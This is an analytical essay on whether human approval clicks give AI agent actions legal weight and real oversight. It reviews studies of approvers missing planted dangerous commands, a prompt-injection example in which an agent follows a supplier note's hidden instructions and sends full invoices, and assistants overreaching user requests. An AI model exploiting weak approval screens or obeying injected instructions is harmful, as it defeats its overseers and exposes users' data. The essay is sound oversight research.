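They call the principle functional equivalence and the person who organised the work the human orchestrator. The principle is a practical default, and they don't claim that machines and people are morally equal. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) said only that the law "may need to" treat the contributions this way, but in the later article they say that it must.

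In copyright, courts and registrars would presume that the orchestrator, or the company that commissioned the work, owned all of it. An applicant would have to identify the person who started and organised the work, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the final version. An opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the system produced the work without meaningful human orchestration.

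The inventors on a patent would be the people who organised the AI-assisted search, checked the result and reduced it to practice, even if the AI supplied the crucial idea. They would have to explain how to reproduce the invention and disclose what the AI contributed. Congress would need to change the law, because inventorship now depends on conception.

Mukherjee and Chang would also stop asking whose decision caused an injury. In dangerous fields, developers might be liable without fault, and the companies that use agents would be liable more often than they are now. Either could reduce its liability by proving that it had tested and monitored the system properly. For common but less serious harms, they suggest funds that pay without proof of fault, like the US programme for vaccine injuries.

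Approval would therefore still matter for copyright, as one of several conditions. But the argument doesn't fit an approve-only deployment very well, because the contributions there are easy to separate. The agent wrote all 400 lines. The employee's 960 yes-or-no answers carry at most one bit of information each, or 120 bytes in total, about as much as a short text message. An agent that learned from those answers might slowly come to reflect the employee's preferences, but the log would still show where the code came from. A rival could probably use the log to defeat the presumption, unless somebody else at the company had directed the agent closely enough to count as the orchestrator.

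The more general objection is that functional equivalence discards the human authorship requirement. Under *Thaler*, a human has to create the work. Under the proposal, a company could own expression that no human had determined, as long as its origin was unclear and somebody had organised the process. Mukherjee and Chang reply that the rights would go to people, not machines, and that copyright law adapted to photographs and software without requiring proof of humanity in every pixel or line of code. Their reply addresses the fear of rights for machines, but not the view that the public should be free to copy whatever no human wrote.

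Uncertainty is also no reason to prefer one default over another. Courts often have to decide cases with missing evidence, and they do so by placing the burden of proof on one side. American copyright law already does this, since a claimant who can't show a human contribution gets no protection for it. This can be hard on a user whose ideas did shape the result, but presuming a human contribution would be hard on a competitor who copied something the machine produced.

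Mukherjee and Chang also want researchers to use logs and statistical methods to estimate how much of a work the human's prompts explain. If those estimates became good enough for a court, judges could separate the human's contribution from the AI's in more works and would have less need to treat the two as equivalent.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can be held responsible for something over which the operator had limited control. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The difference is that the operator takes the blame and protects the technology.

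One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water just over four minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Fewer readers would have learned that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, or that the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing.

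Elish argues that the system around the pilots made their mistakes likely and then made those mistakes look like the whole explanation. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot counts as having failed.

An approval step can have the same effect. The agent paused as designed and correctly displayed an order for 5,000 seals, so its developer can say that the product worked without mentioning that the employee had 30 seconds to notice the extra zero.

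Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and whenever Uber's system was driving, it disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The safety driver had been looking down. Mukherjee and Chang report that a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

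Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and the two can differ. In a civil case over the purchase order or the burnt technician, the manufacturer would normally pay. The employee is more likely to be blamed inside the company, by losing their job after an internal finding of "human error".

She also accepts that not every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The operators had no way of seeing the fault because the machine reported that it hadn't delivered the dose. An approver is easier to blame than those operators, because the error is often on the screen. A clearer display could therefore strengthen the case against the approver without giving them any more time to read it.

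### Green's burden of proof

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021), a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can justify adopting a doubtful system by presenting the human as the safeguard. When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the human. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he gives the commercial example of people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts. They have many cases and a tight schedule, and may not be good at judging such decisions anyway.

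Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval.

His proposal concerns governments, but the first half of it could also apply to a private company. The pump manufacturer would have to show in advance that a person can catch a bad purchase order or a bad structural drawing in 30 seconds, and it could hardly show this for the drawing. At present, the burden usually falls on an injured person, who has to prove afterward that the company's approval step was useless.

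One reply is that even a poor check is better than none. Suppose the agent places 100 mistaken orders a year, each costing $4,000 to put right, and the employee catches ten of them. That saves the company $40,000 a year, which it would lose if it removed the approval step because the employee misses 90% of the errors. Some of the errors a tired reviewer catches might also be dangerous.

This is right if nothing else changes. But the approval step may be why the company felt safe giving the agent so much to do. If the managers would have let an agent without an approver place only 200 small orders a year, but let one with an approver place 20,000 orders of any size, the company may be worse off with the approval step than without it.

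Green doesn't recommend simply removing human oversight. The employee could stay at the screen and stop any problems they notice, as long as the manufacturer didn't offer their presence as proof that the system was safe. But if a new algorithm would make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, Green's burden of proof would mean that people kept suffering from the officials' mistakes while the agency gathered its evidence.

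### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it then became common in the debate over autonomous weapons. The group wanted to rule out weapons that choose their own targets, but it also saw that adding a person might achieve very little. A soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, knowing nothing else about what is there, is in much the same position as an employee who presses Approve.

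Governments haven't agreed on the standard. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It avoids the word "control" and doesn't require a person to approve each target. At the United Nations, countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. A draft by a group of government experts refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding agreement by the end of that year, but none is in force.

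In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly. They argued that humans have such control over a system if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

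Suppose the pump factory needs 500 seals this month and would need only 300 if a customer cancelled. An agent that reads the production schedule and adjusts the order tracks the company's reasons even if nobody approves the order, while an agent that orders 5,000 in either case doesn't. Approval could correct the second agent if the employee knew the schedule and rejected orders that didn't match it, because the employee and the agent together would then track the company's reasons. An employee who sees only a quantity and a price can't do that. The order might also be traced to the engineer who set the agent up, rather than to the employee, if that engineer understands what the agent can do.

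Control in this sense therefore neither requires approval nor follows from it. But the standard is much harder to apply than a rule requiring approval, because a court would have to decide whose reasons matter and what the agent would have done if those reasons had been different.

### Why the final choice may not settle authorship

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, applies this standard to creative work. Someone can write many prompts, generate hundreds of versions and make the final selection while working almost entirely within the possibilities the system offers. Someone else can leave nearly all the execution to the system and still decide the theme, structure and what counts as good. Cao concludes that authorship doesn't depend on who made the final decision or how much a person did by hand.

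Tracking must be adjusted somewhat for this purpose, because artists often don't know what they want when they start. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system has followed the instruction, but that is little evidence that the user's reasons shaped the picture. An unexpected result may change the user's mind about what the picture is for. Cao therefore requires that the creator's reasons can develop during the work, that the creator reflects on the changes, and that the new reasons affect what happens next. The creator must also be able to reject the system's usual direction and start a different one.

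An approver in a strictly approve-only deployment can develop reasons and reflect on them, but can do little with them beyond stopping a proposal. Cao's standard is stricter than American copyright law in some respects and more generous in others. An employee who picks 12 of 300 pictures for a calendar could have a thin copyright in the selection, but Cao would presumably ask whether the employee could have requested a different kind of picture. A person who can't draw but directs every stage of a picture might meet Cao's conditions and still fail to persuade the Copyright Office. Cao doesn't claim that meeting these conditions is enough to make someone an author.

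### Answering for an agent

Approving actions one at a time can also miss harm that is visible only across many of them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But by the end of the week, most of the people the agent has turned away are her own students, who tend to ask at short notice. She might have approved each refusal without seeing the pattern. Reviewing every message would also remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

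They propose that she oversee the agent mostly before and after it acts. Beforehand, she would write down its purposes, what it may and may not do, the commitments it should respect (such as supervising students), and when it must stop and ask her. Afterwards, she would review what it had done over a longer period and revise the instructions. The agent would still need her approval in the cases she had specified in advance.

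On this view, a carefully written standing approval with regular inspection could be better oversight than 960 separate clicks. Article 22 could still rule out standing approval for some decisions, such as rejecting job applicants.

Baum and colleagues also distinguish being answerable for a harm from being to blame for it. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, the research leader owes the author an explanation, even if she could not have foreseen that particular mistake, because she had the chance to take precautions when she set the agent up. She may be to blame if she can neither justify what she did nor give a good excuse. The company that supplied the agent may also be answerable, but that doesn't reduce her responsibility.

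This account fits the person who sets up an agent much better than the person who approves its proposals. The pump manufacturer's employee didn't write the agent's instructions and can't revise them, so the manager who wrote them would owe the technician or the rejected applicant most of the explanation. The account would need some extension to cover the manufacturer itself, since Baum and colleagues limit it to a single human principal and exclude institutions.

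They concede that written policies and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", just as approval can. A manager could sign the same inspection report every Friday without opening it. Their account also leaves open who must pay for the harm. An explanation may matter a good deal to the applicant, but the technician also needs money for medical bills.

### Carrying the liability and owning nothing

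Under current US law, the pump manufacturer can owe money for the purchase order and for injuries caused by the code, while owning no copyright in the code and no valid patent on the valve. These liabilities and missing rights fall mainly on the company, but they can also fall on one person. Suppose a freelance programmer approves an agent's 400 lines of code unchanged and sells them to a client, promising that they work and that she owns them. She may have to pay damages if the code fails, and she can't stop a rival from copying it. She has probably also broken her promise about ownership.

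Cao, citing research by Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, describes a similar imbalance in how people judge AI-assisted work and calls it "losing on both sides". People tend to blame users for harmful results, because the users chose to publish them, but split the credit for good results between the users and the system.

Mukherjee and Chang want the law to keep rights and responsibility linked, although their own rules could still assign the two to different parties. They reject a free-standing right in AI output partly because it might leave nobody with a duty to warn customers or recall a faulty product. A company that can stop rivals from copying its software also has more reason to pay for careful checking, because it can earn more from the software. And it seems unfair for the programmer to bear the whole risk of a product that anyone else may sell.

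The first argument against aligning liability and copyright is that they affect different people. Liability protects the injured technician, who gains nothing if the manufacturer also has a copyright. A copyright restricts everyone else who might want to use the code, including people who had nothing to do with the accident. Courts don't generally treat paying for harm as a reason to own something. An editor who approves a reader's letter for publication may make the newspaper liable for libel, but the reader keeps the copyright in the letter. Code written by an AI agent, however, may have no human author, in which case no one holds the copyright if the approver doesn't.

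Approval also takes very little time. If every click created a copyright, 20 employees working at the pump manufacturer's pace could produce 19,200 protected works a day. Legislators could instead align copyright and liability by cutting the liability of anyone who owns no copyright, but the technician would then bear more of the cost of the burn.

These objections are weaker against giving rights to someone who directs an agent closely for a month and then can't prove which ideas were hers. She has done much more than approve, and a presumption in her favour might be fairer than the present rule. The freelance programmer who only clicked Approve has a weaker claim to a change in the law, and she can deal with some of the risk herself by charging more, buying insurance, no longer promising that she owns the code, and asking the client to limit what she must pay if the code fails.

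## What people do when asked to approve

The pump manufacturer's log shows that the employee answered 960 proposals, but not what the employee noticed or understood about them, which several of the legal tests depend on. A data protection regulator wants to know whether anyone assessed the job application, and a prosecutor whether anyone recognised the bribe. Researchers have asked approvers about their habits and counted their clicks, but in the most useful studies they plant a bad proposal and see who stops it.

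### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Yinan Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how carefully they checked the agents' code and approval requests.

The answers gave little support for that. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

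Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for actions involving passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for use of the internet or outside services. A reviewer can come back to code on the screen, but someone approving a command has to predict what it will do. Developers who habitually inspected the diff, a line-by-line list of changes, were more careful than others about four of the riskier types of action, perhaps because the diff gave them something definite to check.

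Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, so approval may be weakest where agents do the most on their own. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful reviewers. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who know the risks prefer to watch the agent work and interrupt it. Everyone answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first.

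These answers matter for legal tests that depend on what someone knew. A developer who has heard of agents leaking passwords and approves access to a password file without looking can't easily claim that a leak was unforeseeable. Half the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. If the pump manufacturer's employee said the same about purchase orders, that would weaken the company's case for undoing the order as a mistake.

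The researchers recruited respondents for their survey about careless approval over five weeks in August and September 2026, through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, and many people seem to have clicked through the survey. The discarded submissions included 251 that took less than 13 minutes and five that identified themselves as bots or language models. One contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

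The 61% also isn't an error rate, because it counts only what developers remember and are willing to admit, and because approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can be sensible. Developers weren't asked which commands they had already put on a list of permitted ones, so two developers with the same habits might have been thinking of different requests.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider powers over the computer,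 so many approvers at least try to focus on the requests that need checking. One interviewee complained that careful checking defeated the purpose of having an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What the clicks can't show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, which may be true, but the rate alone can't establish it. If three of every 100 proposals are bad, a reviewer who rejects only those three has the same 97% approval rate as one who rejects three at random without reading any, and so approves nearly all the bad ones.

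In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 code changes that AI agents had written and popular open-source projects had accepted in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the changes needed a fix that the researchers could confirm. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's changes in the same projects. An attentive reviewer would therefore have had good reason to approve most of the agents' work, but the low rate doesn't show that reviewers were attentive. The paper cites research in which 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no recorded human review. A count of fixes also leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.

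Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This is some evidence that they think harder about plans. The difference could also arise because a plan contains many choices, any of which a user might want to change, while a single command may do one obvious thing.

More experienced users often stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action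 beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Watching an agent and stopping it now and then is a reasonable way to supervise a program, although in 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which had little to do with supervision. It would be a poor defence under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a recruiter who supervises an agent this way hasn't considered the applicants it rejected between interruptions. The same habit might count in the recruiter's favour under the EU's AI Act, which doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

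### Planting a bad proposal

People may approve an agent's proposals because the proposals are good or because they aren't paying attention. To tell which, a researcher needs a proposal known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

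Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing human approval with an automatic check for most users, so it had an interest in the humans doing badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose customer database was at stake might check more carefully. Even so, 5% is very low for a command meant to be obvious. The pump manufacturer's employee reaches the fiftieth prompt 25 minutes into an eight-hour day.

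People did much better in a shorter and simpler experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to answer every request approved about 94% of the necessary actions but only 40.3% of the extra ones, averaging about eight seconds per request. Quick approvals can evidently involve some judgement, at least when there are only 18 requests and they are in plain language.

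Another 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the extra actions they saw. It isn't clear why, but they may have felt that their rules meant the system was already protecting them. The comparison is also imperfect, because their rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan later recruited more people for this group alone.

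Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who answered every request let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, and many were probably glad it had offered. Someone who reads "add $12 travel insurance" and clicks Allow has authorised the purchase, even if they hadn't asked for insurance. The purchase counts as overreach in the experiment, but a court would probably treat it as a valid sale.

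The proportion of bad proposals may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. Seven of the 18 proposals in Yan's study went too far, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary ones, which is closer to what a real approver faces.

### When the danger isn't in the request

Some bad proposals look harmless even to a careful reviewer. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a file called "report.csv", then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

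In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests like this on 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom saw one of four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Together they made 960 decisions, as many as the pump manufacturer's employee makes in a day.

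| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

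Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but with only 20 people using each screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly as the screens improved, so some of the extra caution may have been indiscriminate. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

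On the two screens that worked best, the typical decision took longer than the 30 seconds the pump manufacturer's employee has for each proposal. Giving the employee a fuller log without more time might therefore achieve little.

The results also suggest that a bad approval is often not the approver's fault. A volunteer who saw only "send report.csv to the auditor" could not have discovered the full invoices, however long they looked. Under data protection law, a review can therefore fail because the screen left out relevant data, even if the reviewer did nothing wrong.

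### Reading the file and still agreeing

An approver may also read everything and then trust the machine over the evidence. Researchers first described this automation bias in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, even though the radiologists were looking at images that showed the suggestion was wrong.

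The best recent evidence about hiring comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people in the United States chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to read the CVs and, in most rounds, saw recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI system's.

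Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' selections had a white majority when the system recommended only white candidates, compared with about 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the system had a milder bias, modelled on real AI systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. In some conditions, even people who rated the recommendations as poor moved towards them.

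Because the four qualified candidates were equally good, someone could read every CV, make a defensible selection each time, and still pass on nearly all of the system's bias. An employer that checked these decisions one by one would find nothing to correct. The participants weren't professional recruiters, but prior hiring experience made no clear difference to the results.

The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) also reports that bias dropped by 13% when people first took a test of their unconscious associations. The results in the paper itself pointed in that direction, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't count on such a test to fix the problem.

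Medical studies find that AI advice can help or harm, depending on whether it is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than with no advice. The review also reports that explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong one more. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a list of possible diagnoses from an AI model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased, and having the model reason longer didn't restore it.

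But people don't always defer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. Some of those doctors presumably saw a good suggestion and didn't take it. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies found that people often overrode AI recommendations.

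Overriding an algorithm doesn't always improve the decision. Some judges do better than the algorithm, but a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from its recommendations. A judge who departs from a recommendation for a bad reason has still made the decision personally, which satisfies a rule that requires only a human decision but may break a rule against discrimination.

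### What a court could take from this

Figures about other people are better evidence of what a company should have expected than of what a particular employee did, since they can't prove that the employee approved something without reading it. If a technician is burned because of the 400 lines of code, the pump manufacturer may say that it relied on its employee to catch dangerous changes. The technician's lawyer can answer that most of Anthropic's testers missed a command chosen for being obviously dangerous, and that they got worse as the prompts went on. This helps the claim against the company more than a claim against the employee, who did roughly what most people do.

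In a criminal case, the same figures would help the employee. If 86% of testers let a plainly dangerous command through, an employee's approval of a $20,000 payment is weak evidence that they knew it was a bribe.

The hiring experiment raises a harder problem for data protection law. Its participants had the CVs, some time to read them and complete freedom to choose someone else. An employer who gave properly trained recruiters the same conditions might well persuade a regulator that the review was real, even though applicants would get close to the result the machine had recommended. The UK regulator's advice about reviewers who routinely agree could apply here, but only if the employer couldn't show that the recruiters had assessed the recommendations.

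Rules that reserve a decision for a professional face the same difficulty. A review that takes 1.2 seconds, a figure Cigna disputes, would be doubtful even without evidence from psychology experiments. But a doctor could spend ten minutes on a patient's history and then refuse a test mainly because the software had suggested refusing it. The file would show everything California's law requires the doctor to consider, and even the doctor might not know how much the suggestion had mattered.

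### When attention makes no difference

The supplier of the 5,000 seals doesn't need this research to hold the manufacturer to its order, because the manufacturer would be bound even if nobody had looked at the order. If an experiment found that approvers missed 99% of errors, companies would have a good reason to change their purchasing systems, but they would still be bound by the contracts they had already made.

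How attentively a person reviews an agent's work also matters little for copyright and patents. An employee who caught every planted error in the code and the valve design would still not be the author of the code or the inventor of the valve.

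## What an approval step would need in order to pass

More attention from the employee wouldn't be enough to give the pump manufacturer a copyright or a patent. The manufacturer could also let the employee edit the agent's proposals, or show the applicant's CV beside the proposed rejection. Most changes like these help under some legal tests and make no difference under others. Many also take time, and the agent sends a new proposal every 30 seconds.

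### One feature at a time

Letting the employee edit would help a copyright claim most, and editing can be quick. Kent Keirsey's company made more than 35 edits in ten minutes to create *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, the AI image that the Copyright Office registered for its selection and arrangement (Patry, 2025, *Cheese and AI*). That is about one edit every 17 seconds, less time than the pump manufacturer's employee has for each click. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, notes that the final image isn't markedly different from the first version and infers that the Office doesn't require much rearranging. An employee who could edit the 400 lines might therefore gain some copyright without slowing down much. But raising a temperature limit from 90 degrees to 95 isn't creative, and the lines the employee left alone would still have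 no author.

Letting the reviewer choose among alternatives is only a limited help. If the agent offered three versions of the code, choosing among them might not be enough for copyright. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026), the intellectual property lawyer Michael Justus doubts that selecting and arranging two or three outputs is creative enough, and thinks a claim needs "bespoke curation into a creative whole from many options". Choosing among three valve designs wouldn't make the employee an inventor either, because picking the best one is still only recognising it. For the job applicant, the useful alternatives are different outcomes, such as an interview or a request for a missing certificate. A reviewer who can only block a rejection can't choose either of those.

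If the employee could give reasons for rejecting the agent's output, the legal effect would depend on their content. An employee who supplies the wording of a warning screen can become an author, and one who explains how to shape the valve's disc can become an inventor. In data protection law, reasons are useful evidence that somebody assessed the case. But a system that collects reasons only when the reviewer disagrees with the agent will have none for applicants whom both rejected, and those applicants are the ones likely to complain.

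Time, training, authority and evidence do little for a reviewer who doesn't have all four. A recruiter who has ten minutes but not the candidate's CV can only reread the agent's two sentences. A case about debt collection shows that the source of the evidence matters too.

Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, used software and non-lawyers to prepare lawsuits against debtors. One lawyer, Ralph Gulko, approved them, usually 300 to 400 a day. One of his screens showed the draft complaint, and the other showed the debtor's name, address and balance, with any warnings. But the software had filled in the complaint from the same data, so comparing the screens could reveal a copying error but not a debt that didn't exist. Nobody at the firm had looked at the credit card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to the firm's client. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler,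 LLP* (2014), Judge Kevin McNulty held that the firm had misled a debtor by suing him without a real review by a lawyer.

An approval screen has the same weakness if the evidence it shows is the agent's own account of the work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of an agent's logs shortened or obscured what the agent had decided. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The manufacturer's screen should therefore show the CV itself, the stock count or the pump's data sheet.

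The table begins with the employee's present position, with two buttons and 30 seconds, and then adds one feature at a time.

| Feature added | Does the purchase order bind the company? | Copyright in the code | Patent on the valve | Real review of the applicant | Engineer's seal | Liability if the code injures someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | No | No | No | Company exposed for rushing the work |
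| Power to edit | Yes | In creative changes only | Only if the edit supplies an inventive idea | Helps, if the reviewer can change the outcome | No | Employee may answer for careless edits |
| Choice among real alternatives | Yes | Thin, if the selection is creative | No | Helps, if the alternatives are different outcomes | No | Little change |
| Rejection with reasons | Yes | In wording the employee supplies | Only if the message supplies an inventive idea | Helps as evidence | Only if the engineer directs the work from early on | A written warning shows that the company knew of the danger |
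| More time | Yes | No | No | Necessary, not enough | No | Weaker claim against the company, stronger against the employee |
| Relevant training | Yes | No | No | Necessary, not enough | Licence necessary, not enough | A court may expect more of the employee |
| Authority to refuse | Yes | No | No | Necessary, not enough | Necessary, not enough | Employee has less of an excuse |
| Agent's evidence beside its proposal | Yes | No | No | Necessary, not enough | Helps to check the data | Harder to call the harm unforeseeable |

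The purchase order binds the manufacturer in every row, but a better review could still help the manufacturer undo it. If a buyer had spent ten minutes on the order and honestly misread the quantity, the supplier could no longer argue that the manufacturer had knowingly ordered with almost no information.

Several changes that protect the public also make the employee easier to blame. If the employee had an hour to review the code and the screen showed a failed test, they would have little excuse for approving faulty code.

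Approval by a trained recruiter who has the CV, enough time and the power to choose another outcome would probably satisfy data protection law. But an engineer's approval could have every feature in the table and still not meet North Carolina's version of responsible charge, if the agent finished the drawing before the engineer became involved.

### The arithmetic of 960 proposals

At ten minutes each, one person can review 48 proposals in an eight-hour day, which is 5% of the 960. Reviewing all of them would take 160 hours, or 20 people working a full day without a break.

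*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the general problem as one of span of control, meaning that agents act faster and more often than the person legally responsible for them can supervise. It cites research finding that the problem is worst where work is easy to do and hard to check. For example, an agent might produce the structural drawing in minutes, and an engineer might need days to check it. Other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and they can't supply the human judgement that some of the tests require.

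Suppose the manufacturer hires 19 more reviewers, for a total of 20. If the ones who handle job applications have the right training, information and authority, their decisions should count as real reviews. The company would still have no author for the code, no inventor for the valve and no engineer in charge of the drawing. Each reviewer would also see only a twentieth of the agent's work and could easily miss a pattern across many decisions. If the agent doubled its output, the manufacturer would need 40 reviewers.

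Batches make patterns easier to see. An order for 5,000 seals stands out in a list where the last 11 orders were for 500 each. But batching doesn't give the reviewer more time. An employee who received 20 batches of 48 proposals in an eight-hour day would have 24 minutes for each batch, which is still 30 seconds a proposal. Approving a batch of job rejections at that speed therefore fails the same test as approving them one by one, and an engineer can't properly seal a batch of unfamiliar drawings either.

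With sampling, one employee can spend ten minutes on each of 48 proposals while the other 912 go through unreviewed. If ten of the day's 960 proposals are bad, a random sample of 48 has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Sampling works better for measuring the agent. Over 20 working days the reviewer would check 960 proposals, enough to estimate roughly how often the agent goes wrong, provided the reviewer recognises the mistakes. Such checks could help the manufacturer show that it had taken reasonable care, and they could be part of good oversight under the EU's AI Act. They would not help an applicant outside the sample, because nobody would have considered that applicant's rejection.

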